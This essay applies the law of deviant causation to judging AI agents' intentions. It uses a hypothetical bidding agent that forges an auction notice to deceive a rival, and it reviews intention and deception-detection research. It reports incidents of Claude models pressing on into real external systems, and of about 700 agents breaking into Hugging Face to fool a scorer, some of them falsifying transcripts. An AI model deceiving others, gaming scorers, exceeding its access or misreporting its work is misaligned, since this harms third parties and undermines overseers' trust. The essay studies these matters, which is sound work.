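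In practice, German courts have treated even large deviations from the intended course of events as inessential. The 2015 case concerned a nineteen-year-old who struck a friend from behind with a metal bar, drove off, came back and found him still alive, and then cut his throat. The court held that the blows with the bar were a completed murder. A case note from FAU (2016) calls it problematic to treat the second attack as foreseeable, since it required a fresh decision by the attacker. In BGH (2025), a man stabbed his former wife in a car at the side of a motorway. She fled in panic onto the carriageway, where a lorry killed her. He had not thought it possible that she would run onto the road, but the court held that he could have foreseen it and was guilty of murder. Like the man under the piano, she died while running away, but running across a motorway is much more dangerous than running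 on an ordinary street.

Foreseeability is an odd test for whether a deviation matters. The offender must actually intend the death, but it is enough that he *could* have foreseen the route, which is roughly the standard for negligence. According to Puppe (2008), the prevailing view treats a deviation as essential when the offender could not have foreseen it, and then allows punishment for an attempt together with negligently causing the same result. These two parts are hard to reconcile, because negligence normally requires foreseeability too.

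Still, the rule is a workable substitute for plan-matching, because a court need not reconstruct a plan that the offender may never have formed in detail. Under the rule, the gunman with the pigs is probably guilty only of an attempt, unless people in the area know that shots tend to stampede the herd. Deviation also mattered in a drug-smuggling case reported in the online journal HRRS, where the court refused to attribute the completed import to a man who had helped set it in motion. The court left open whether such deviations matter only because of what the offender intended, the same question that divides Robinson from the drafters of the Model Penal Code.

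### The two assassins

Bernstein argues in *Deviant Causation and the Law* that the law has no adequate way of dealing with deviant causal chains. In the central example, Assassin A shoots at a victim and misses. The shot wakes Assassin B, sent by a different agency to kill the same person, and B shoots the victim dead. A intended the death, acted on that intention, and was a but-for cause of it, since B would have slept on if A had not fired. A therefore seems to satisfy the definition of murder, but Bernstein thinks A should be guilty only of attempted murder.

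In this example, the death closely resembles the one A planned. The victim dies of a gunshot, as A intended, so a court that measured how far events differed from the plan might well convict A. The victim of a stampede dies in a very different way. Bernstein concludes that similarity cannot be the main criterion, and doubts that anyone could measure it. If a poisoner runs late and pushes her victim off a balcony instead, in clear weather rather than the storm she had hoped for, it is hard to say how closely the killing matches her plan.

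But Bernstein's account of the existing law seems too bleak, because it relies heavily on the but-for test and treats foreseeability as a matter of negligence law. New Jersey's statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 2C:2-3*, adds to the Model Penal Code's test a requirement that the result not be too "dependent on another's volitional act". In *State v. Pelham*, a New Jersey court quoted an earlier ruling that a jury may find such dependence and refuse to convict a defendant of murder, even if the defendant was a but-for cause of the death. This directly addresses the case of Assassin A. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-215*, Hawaii's code follows a suggestion by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and has separate provisions for natural events, such as a stampede, and for other people's choices.

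Hart and Honoré also explain why another person's choice might matter. The Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-217* quotes their remark about crimes that require no guilty mind. When harm comes about only through an independent person's deliberate act or some extraordinary event, they say, the "plain man's protest" would be that the accused "did not do it". This resembles Peacocke's reason for saying that the patient does not act when the neurophysiologist takes over. But the German court's 2015 judgment cites earlier cases in which a third person deliberately finished the killing and the deviation still counted as inessential. Assassin A has a better defence than most attackers in such cases, because A's shot missed altogether and only woke someone up.

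Bernstein objects that foreseeability would not help, because the victim's death was foreseeable and only the process was not. The German rule and the D.C. draft avoid this objection by applying the test to the process, but the result then depends on how narrowly the process is described. The same death is foreseeable if described as resulting from "panic after a gunshot" but not from "these pigs running through that gap." In *Mauney v. Gulf Refining Co.*, a Mississippi civil case of 1942 that Bernstein discusses, a woman running from a fire that the company had negligently started tripped over a chair in her own bakery and miscarried. The court held that the company could not have foreseen the chair. Hart and Honoré complained that if courts regularly demanded such detail, hardly anyone would recover damages for this kind of harm.

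Another repair is to require that the causation not be deviant. Bernstein rejects this because some deviant killings should count as murder, as when a bullet ricochets off a slab of marble into its intended victim. Defendants could also claim, "I didn't intend for the death to happen in that particular way", and a court would have trouble checking. This second worry applies less to a test of what people in general could foresee, because such a test does not depend on the defendant's word.

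Some of Bernstein's cases are easier than they look. In one, Jane is preparing poison for Jacintha when she nervously breaks the bottle, and Jacintha slips on a splinter of the glass and dies. Bernstein thinks the law must count this as at least an attempt. German law requires the offender to have started the attempt before the fatal act or to start it with that act. This rules out liability for a completed intentional killing here, and it is doubtful that dropping a bottle starts a poisoning. The same requirement protects a would-be killer who accidentally runs over her intended victim on the way to buy a hatchet, as in Chisholm's case of the nephew.

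### Why the route should matter if the intention is the same

None of these tests explains why a killer should benefit from a strange route. The gunman's state of mind was the same as an ordinary murderer's, and he had done everything he meant to do before the pigs moved. One answer is that he should not, because attempts and successes deserve equal punishment. On this view, two people who fire with the same aim and care have made the same choice, and neither controls whether the victim turns his head. Robinson reports that some scholars think resulting harm should make no difference, but describes general agreement that murder is graded more seriously than attempted murder. The Model Penal Code grades most attempts like the completed crime, but makes an exception for the most serious ones.

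The opposite view accepts moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on things they do not control. This explains why a murderer might deserve more blame than someone who misses. But it does not by itself reduce the gunman's blame, since he caused his victim's death. To justify a reduction, a defender has to add that a bad result counts against someone only if it is sufficiently *his doing*, and not merely something his action set off. This addition is reasonable because it explains why the death by piano does not make the gunman a murderer, and it bases the reduction on what he did rather than on better motives. But it also requires an account of which results are someone's doing, and the deviant cases show how hard it is to give one.

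Fair labelling, the principle that the name of a conviction should describe the wrong accurately, offers a more modest reason. "Murder" suggests that the gunman killed his victim intentionally, which is doubtful, while "attempted murder" leaves out that the victim died because of him. Convicting him of the attempt and of a lesser offence of causing death would cover both the attempt and the death. Someone who believes in equal punishment can accept this too, because the choice of label doesn't determine how long he should spend in prison.

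The motorway case shows that a conviction can change without changing the sentence. The trial court convicted the man of attempted murder together with bodily harm resulting in death, because he had not foreseen the lorry. It could have reduced his sentence because the murder was only attempted, but it refused because his attack had caused the woman's death and he had already wounded her severely. The Federal Court changed the conviction to murder and left the life sentence in place. Murder seems the right label, since the woman ran into the road to escape his knife. The trial court's combination of offences would have suited the gunman with the pigs better.

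## Judging an AI agent whose harmful result came about by luck

An AI agent, a program that takes actions such as sending emails or placing bids to complete a task, can also cause the harm it was aiming at in a way it did not plan. Suppose a company tells its bidding agent to buy some used machinery as cheaply as possible at Tuesday's auction. The only serious rival is a firm called Alder. The agent emails Alder a forged notice that the auction has moved to Thursday, and attaches a long catalogue to make the notice look genuine. Nobody at Alder reads the email, but the attachment is so large that it crashes Alder's server, so Alder cannot log in on Tuesday and misses the auction.

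This is consequential deviance, as with the gunman and the pigs. The agent sent exactly the message it had planned to send, and the message kept Alder away, which was the point of sending it. But the agent expected someone at Alder to believe the notice, and nobody did. It tried to deceive Alder and failed, and it kept Alder out of the auction without doing so intentionally. (For now, words like "expected" can stand as shorthand for what the agent's reasoning and internal states represent.)

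### Other ways for the plan to go wrong

The causal chain can also go wrong before the agent sends its message. Suppose the agent plans to write that the auction has moved to another building, but its planning uses so much memory that the software cuts the output short. Alder receives only a fragment of an old template, "auction postponed", believes it and stays away. The agent's plan caused the output, and the output had the effect the agent wanted, but only by accident. If the agent had planned an equally long birthday greeting, it would have sent the same fragment. This is basic deviance, with an output in place of a bodily movement, and arguably the agent did not lie.

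An investigator can test the sensitivity condition on an AI agent by restoring it to its earlier state, changing the plan, and checking whether the output changes to fit. For climbers, this test is mostly a thought experiment. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses similar interventions on agents in a simple grid world, altering their written reasoning or internal activations to see how their choice of actions changes. The investigator still has to decide what counts as part of the agent. The deviance is basic if the software that cut the message short is part of the agent, as a nerve is part of a person, and consequential if that software is a separate program that handles the agent's finished output.

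To illustrate mistaken-identity deviance, suppose the agent also wants to keep out a smaller firm, Birch. It sends the forged notice to an address it thinks is Birch's, but the address is Alder's, and someone there reads the notice and believes it. The agent intentionally deceived whoever received the email, but it did not intentionally keep Alder away, just as the nephew who mistook his uncle for a business rival did not intentionally kill his uncle.

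Real agents make mistakes about their targets too. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They apparently had no aim of entering a real organisation's systems, so doing so by mistake was not a lucky success. But one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system, and the mistake does not explain what it did from that point.

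In a long-shot version, the forged notice is so clumsy that only one reader in a hundred would believe it, and the exhausted employee who opens it at Alder happens to be that reader. Everything goes as planned, so any doubt about whether the agent deceived her intentionally concerns its success rate, which is only about 0.01 on Shepherd's measure. That seems a weak reason for doubt. A swindler whose letters fool one person in a thousand deceives that person intentionally, because deceiving someone is more like breaking a lamp than like hitting a bullseye. A low success rate also matters less when a program can easily repeat its attempts. If the agent sent the same notice to 300 firms and each had an independent one per cent chance of believing it, the chance of fooling at least one would be about 95 per cent. It would be odd if the agent deceived someone intentionally when it sent the notice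 in bulk but not when it sent the notice once.

### Deceiving someone or only trying to

An agent can lie without being believed, but it has deceived someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. Suppose an employee at Alder reads the notice too quickly and thinks it says the auction has been cancelled. She now has a false belief because of the agent's lie, and Alder misses the auction, but her belief is not quite the one the agent was trying to give her.

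The agent needed her to believe that there would be no auction on Tuesday, and she did. The story about Thursday was only a means to that belief. Her mistake therefore looks like the goalkeeper's touch that fails to keep the ball out. The agent seems to have deceived her about Tuesday and only tried to deceive her about Thursday.

That verdict depends on why she misread the notice. If she would have understood an honest reminder that the auction was on Tuesday, then the falsehood in the notice helped to mislead her. But suppose a colleague had wrongly told her that any email about the auction would mean a cancellation, so she read only the subject line. An honest reminder would then have misled her too. In that case, her false belief came from receiving the email, not from the lie in it, and the agent only tried to deceive her. In McDonnell's terms, the lie was more specific than her false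 belief required.

The comparison with an honest message is an incomplete test. If the agent knew what the colleague had said, it could send the honest reminder precisely because she would misread it, and so deceive her without stating anything false.

Whether the agent lied also depends on what it believed. If it had the date wrong and thought the auction was on Thursday, its notice was an honest mistake, even if it forged the letterhead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) identifies this as a serious obstacle to testing tools meant to catch deceptive models, since whether a model is deceiving strategically or by reflex depends on its beliefs. The paper mentions the simpler option of detecting false statements regardless of what the model believes. That would flag the unread lie, which is useful, but it would also flag the honest mistake and miss the true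 reminder that the agent sent to mislead.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Testers can use Ward and colleagues' behavioural test to find out what the agent was aiming at. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent still acts the same way. In the auction case, they could arrange for Alder to withdraw beforehand and let the agent know. If the agent no longer sends the notice, keeping Alder away was at least part of its original reason for sending it.

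Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition under two conditions. The agent must choose a best policy in every version of the environment, including versions in which a tester has fixed some outcomes. It must also keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The proof relies on the fact that fixing an outcome at the value it would have had anyway does not change how good the original policy is. If an optimal agent switches once the outcome is fixed, the alternative must now be at least as good, which is what the definition of intention requires. Conversely, if the alternative is at least as good, the agent will switch, because the original is not strictly better.

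One demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for running there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, and so passed the test for intending to get the coin. The first agent had regularly collected coins during training only because they lay where it was going anyway, so its scores alone would have wrongly suggested that it was aiming for them.

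Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that its first answer aimed at getting the user medical help. In another demonstration, they prompted GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

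A third demonstration was harder to interpret because the change in GPT-4's behaviour has at least three explanations. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as the nephew did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence led it to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. In that case, they say, the teaching may have been intentional after all.

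*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a more general problem of this kind, which is that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If testers tell the bidding agent that Alder has withdrawn, it may believe them, or it may just act the way an agent in such a story would. Letting the agent discover the withdrawal through its normal sources should help, though it may still suspect a test.

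The guarantee test can also give the wrong answer about the route. Suppose the agent learns that Alder's server is about to crash for unrelated reasons, so Alder will be unable to bid. The agent then no longer needs to send the notice. A naive reading of the test implies that the agent intended the *crash*, although it had never thought of one. The theorem does not apply to this agent, because it does not choose the best policy in every version of the environment. For example, it would not write to a firm that never reads its email, even though the attachment would have crashed the firm's server.

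For this reason, testers should also check what the agent would do if a given outcome were impossible. If the agent would have sent the same attachment to a server that could not crash, the crash was not part of its plan. Being read was part of its plan if it would not have written to a firm that ignores its email. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* takes a similar test from legal theory, on which agents intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. By that test, the agent did not intend the crash, because the action would not have been a failure if someone had believed the notice and the server had stayed up.

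### Comparing the agent with the best and worst it could have done

Filip Cano Córdoba's thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a numerical measure that does not require anyone to change the agent's beliefs. It calculates how likely the agent's policy is to lead to a harmful state, and compares this with the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy would give:

*intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(lowest)) ÷ (P(highest) − P(lowest))*

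A quotient near 1 means the agent behaves almost as if it were trying to cause the harm. The denominator, which the thesis calls agency, measures how much difference any policy could have made. If agency is small, even a high quotient is weak evidence that the agent was trying to cause the harm.

The thesis illustrates this with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing after a parked truck blocks its view and a puddle makes the road slippery. Along the actual sequence of events, the average quotient was 0.73, but the average agency was only 0.18. Cano Córdoba therefore generated similar sequences with a different puddle, a clearer view or a less cautious pedestrian. After he added twenty of these, the quotient was 0.84 and agency was 0.50, which met his thresholds for evidence of intentional behaviour. This was correct, because he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if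 it got the chance. For a reckless car that ignored the pedestrian, the quotient settled at about 0.53, and the result was inconclusive even with 100 sequences. For a cautious car, the quotient was 0.14.

The low agency in the original sequence suggests that the collision owed a lot to circumstances, even though the car was aiming at it. The added sequences are good evidence of what the car was trying to do, but they don't make the actual collision any more the car's doing. Averaging the sequences therefore mixes evidence about the car's aim with evidence about how much this collision depended on that aim.

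The quotient also doesn't account for how well an agent would do by chance. Suppose that Alder's server crashes whenever it receives a large attachment, and that most of the messages available to the bidding agent have one. The best policy for keeping Alder away succeeds with probability 0.9, the worst with probability 0.1, and choosing messages at random with probability 0.8. An agent that chooses at random then has a quotient of (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875, which would count as strong evidence that it was trying to exclude Alder. An agent that is trying to exclude Alder, but whose clumsy false notices succeed with probability 0.12, has a quotient of only 0.025.

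The thesis acknowledges that a random agent may look intentional, and that the method cannot take an agent's beliefs into account. It gives the example of a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, and so shows evidence of speeding intentionally in slow areas even though it is trying to obey the limit. The thesis replies that this car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That view is sensible for deciding whether the car should be on the road, but less so for deciding whether it was aiming at anything unlawful.

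### Rerunning the episode and recording the plan

Investigators who have a saved copy of the agent can also rerun the episode many times. Imagine 1,000 reruns that start just before the agent writes to Alder. In 900 it sends the forged notice. In 300 of those, someone at Alder believes the notice and stays away, and in 2 the server crashes. These results would show that the agent has a strong tendency to lie, that its plan works about a third of the time, and that the crash was a fluke. Investigators would still need the server's log to find out what actually happened on Tuesday.

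The figures also depend on what the testers keep the same between runs. If they restore Alder's server to its exact original state, it may crash all 900 times, and the deviant route will look more reliable than the planned one. A rare result can still be intended. If the agent had sent the notice in only 1 run out of 1,000, the lie would be unusual for the agent, but in that run it might still have reasoned its way to the lie and sent it in order to exclude Alder.

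A record of the agent's predictions, made before it acts, would be more useful for judging the route. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that produces something like this. Before the agent takes an action that would change something, the model predicts what the action will accomplish for the user's task, lists specific ways the prediction could fail, and only then checks them. The paper separates listing from checking because models that do both at once tend to raise concerns that seem easy to resolve.

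The system is meant to catch errors, but plan-matching also requires the predictions it records. If the bidding agent had recorded that Alder would believe the notice, we could compare that prediction with a log showing an unread email and a crashed server. The agent's record would exist before the outcome, whereas Keil's gunman can say only afterwards that he didn't mean to do it like that. The main weakness of such a record is that the written prediction may not be what led the agent to act, and an agent hiding its aims could write a harmless one.

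The next table shows what these kinds of evidence would probably reveal in each version of the story, assuming the agent believes what testers tell it and records its plan honestly.

| What happened | Does the agent still send the message if Alder is sure to be absent? | Does this route usually work in varied reruns? | Do the logs match the recorded plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder believes the notice | No | Fairly often | Yes |
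| The unread notice crashes the server | No | Rarely | No |
| A garbled output misleads Alder | No | Rarely | No, the output differs |
| Alder believes a very clumsy notice | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Alder receives the notice meant for Birch | Yes | Rarely | No, the recipient differs |

The test of guaranteeing Alder's absence correctly identifies the mistake about the recipient, because the agent would still write to what it took to be Birch. The test doesn't separate any of the other cases, and it is misleading in the garbled case, because an agent with no need to exclude Alder would never have filled its memory with the plan. Reruns give the same result for the clumsy notice and the crash, although only the crash departed from the plan. So we need the guarantee test, or something like it, to establish what the agent was aiming at, and the comparison with the plan to establish whether the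 agent achieved this result in the way it intended.

### How much behaviour can reveal

There are limits to what anyone can learn about an agent's beliefs by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out some of these limits for agents that act on an internal model of the world. They assume that the agent chooses what is best according to its model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the agent is observed.

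Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. They describe two internal models that fit everything an observer could see. On both, the first treatment works for two patients in five and the second for three in five, with the same pattern of blood pressures. If a drug then fixed every patient's blood pressure at the higher level, the success rates on one model would become one in five and four in five, so the second treatment would still be better. On the other model, they would become four in five and two in five, so the first treatment would be better. The AI's past behaviour does not show which model it has, so an observer cannot use it to predict what the AI will do.

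The bidding agent presents the same problem. If every past notice was both misleading and very large, and rivals always stayed away, its behaviour fits either a plan to mislead them or a plan to crash their servers. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several different environments narrows the possibilities, so there is good reason to try the agent on a server that cannot crash. But they also prove that if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

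An observer can use an agent's behaviour to set upper and lower limits on how much harm the agent expects its decision to cause, compared with a default decision. Fairness is harder to judge if it depends on whether the agent thinks its decision would have served someone equally well had they belonged to another group. An observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair in this sense, because any behaviour is compatible with an intention to be fair.

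These results concern only behaviour, so they do not rule out learning more from an agent's written reasoning or internal states. They do mean that judging the agent's plan requires either such evidence or assumptions about how the agent represents the world.

### Motive in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they hoped to fool it. Finding genuine solutions was a less important motive, according to METR, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible.

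The agents' beliefs about the scorer closely resemble the problem of deviance. They had found a way to produce the correct final answer without doing the task, but they thought the scorer would reject it because they had not reached it in the intended way, so they called the scorer "causal". According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to get round, and the real scorer would have accepted the correct answer alone.

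About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found that they recognised that it was outside their tasks and unethical, so the harm was not a matter of luck. They joined because they thought it would help the wider effort to cheat and because they tended to help other agents. Their further aim was to fool the scorer, but they never found a general way to do so in the period METR studied. They therefore carried out their means without reaching their end, unlike the agent in the auction case, whose end comes about even though its means fails. In both cases, the harm alone would give a poor idea of what the agents were trying to do.

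METR inferred the motive from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. This is good evidence, but METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though the examples METR saw were small tests. The agents seemed less inclined to falsify their reasoning, so it may be better evidence of their motives than the record of their actions.

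METR also could not query the main model involved, so it could not rerun the episode with that model or check how the model would have behaved if it had known how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the report on the forum LessWrong, includes complaints about the restrictive terms of OpenAI's access agreement. It also points out that one agent judged the attack malicious and took no part, which suggests that the circumstances did not simply force agents to join. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Both questions are about what the agents were disposed to do, which cannot be determined from the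 damage they happened to cause.

### Why safety and liability need different verdicts

Whether an attempt succeeds hardly matters for safety. The forged notice shows that the bidding agent is willing to deceive a rival, and would show this just as clearly if the email had bounced. The clumsy version is no more reassuring, because a more capable agent with the same aim would write a better lie. In a separate report, METR (2026) plots incidents on two scales, neither of which measures the damage: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and what it did to avoid detection.

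How the harm came about still matters to whoever has to prevent the next incident. If the agent lied, its developer needs to change how it is trained or what it is allowed to do. If an honest agent crashed the server with an oversized catalogue, a limit on attachments might be enough. The agent in this case needs both fixes, and someone who knew only that Alder had missed the auction would not know to make either.

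Liability depends more on the result. Alder loses the same opportunity whether the lie or the crash kept it away, but its legal claim may differ. A claim for deceit normally requires that the victim relied on a false statement, and nobody relied on the unread notice. Alder would probably have to argue that the company was careless about what its agent sent. A human who had sent the notice could be convicted of a criminal attempt, but the law of attempts was designed for defendants with intentions of their own. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests that it would be reasonable to hold the manufacturer of an agent that causes harm intentionally to a higher standard than one whose agent causes it negligently or by accident. On that view, the agent's aim could affect what a person or company owes.

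Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts can assign responsibility without attributing any intention to the machine. Different people choose the objective a system learns to pursue, select its training data, put it to a particular use, give it instructions, and decide whether to correct it when problems appear. Hilbert regards the output as the product of all these people's intentions, so a court should trace each intention, ask how specific it was and what harm the person could foresee, and divide liability accordingly.

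Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses the odds but not how any roll lands, and a developer likewise chooses the process that generates a model's outputs, so the randomness shifts responsibility to the design rather than excusing the developer. People are responsible for a particular output that nobody intended if their decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. Hilbert applies this to the Hugging Face attack, where the operator had disabled safety controls and given the agents the sole aim of scoring well. On this view, the operator remains responsible for the goal even though the agents chose unexpected means.

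This approach is practical and avoids having to prove what an opaque system was planning. But which causal routes to harm count still depends on the category of risk we choose. Lying to competitors is a foreseeable risk of an agent that has an email account and instructions to win cheaply, while crashing a server with a catalogue may not be. Both count if the category is "interfering with rival bidders", whereas only the lie counts if it is "making false statements to rivals". Courts face the same choice when they decide how narrowly to describe the way a victim died.

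Hilbert also says that the chain of human intention behind an output is never broken. An unbroken chain does not show that a result was brought about intentionally, because the chain from the gunman's intention to his victim's death was unbroken too. Hilbert cites Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends, but the agents, not OpenAI's staff, took the attack as a means to a better score. The argument depends mostly on foreseeability, and people can foresee a risk without intending the harm. It may be better to say that responsibility depends on what people could foresee when they made their choices.

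Most people do not seem to share Hilbert's view that only the human choices count. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI higher than the user both as a cause (80.4 against 42.2) and for blame (78.4 against 45). In a second study, when the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants blamed the user much more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4). Carro and Lagnado conclude that people look for whoever acted knowingly and without outside control.

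In further experiments, however, when the AI and the human swapped roles, people saw the human as more of a cause, even for doing the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, people rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less so, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. The hacking in these stories works as the AI planned, so the results do not show whether people would blame a machine less if the harm came about by luck, as they sometimes do with a person. The results do suggest that a jury might want to know who chose the means.

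### Whether to attribute intention at all

Some researchers would object that the bidding agent had no intention that a freak event could fulfil. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems, because doing so encourages people to treat them as human. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the agent deceived Alder intentionally.

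One reply is to use words such as "belief" and "commitment" in a limited sense. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* treats them as operational descriptions of a model's measured behaviour and internal representations. Bellot and colleagues compare this to saying that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful if it predicts what the bear will do, whatever is going on in its head.

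This is enough for the guarantee test and for most safety purposes. An agent that stops sending forged notices when its rival withdraws differs from one that sends large catalogues to everybody, and the difference matters whether or not we call it an intention. It is also enough for comparing a recorded plan with what happened, so we can still describe the crash as a departure from the plan.

It is not clear that attributing an intention from patterns in an agent's behaviour is enough to establish basic deviance. If "the agent intended to mislead Alder" only summarises such a pattern, the intention is not a separate event that could have caused the garbled output in the wrong way. To say that the output matched the plan by accident, one must identify an internal state that represents the plan and explain how it affected the output. Experiments that alter the agent's reasoning or activations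 could provide evidence for both, but patterns in its behaviour could not.

The objection is stronger when the verdict is meant to support blame. Courts and ordinary people blame a killer partly because they think the killer could understand why killing is wrong and could have cared. Neither the guarantee test nor the logs show that the bidding agent could do either. One can therefore accept that the agent tried, in the limited sense, to deceive Alder and still deny that it deserves blame for trying.
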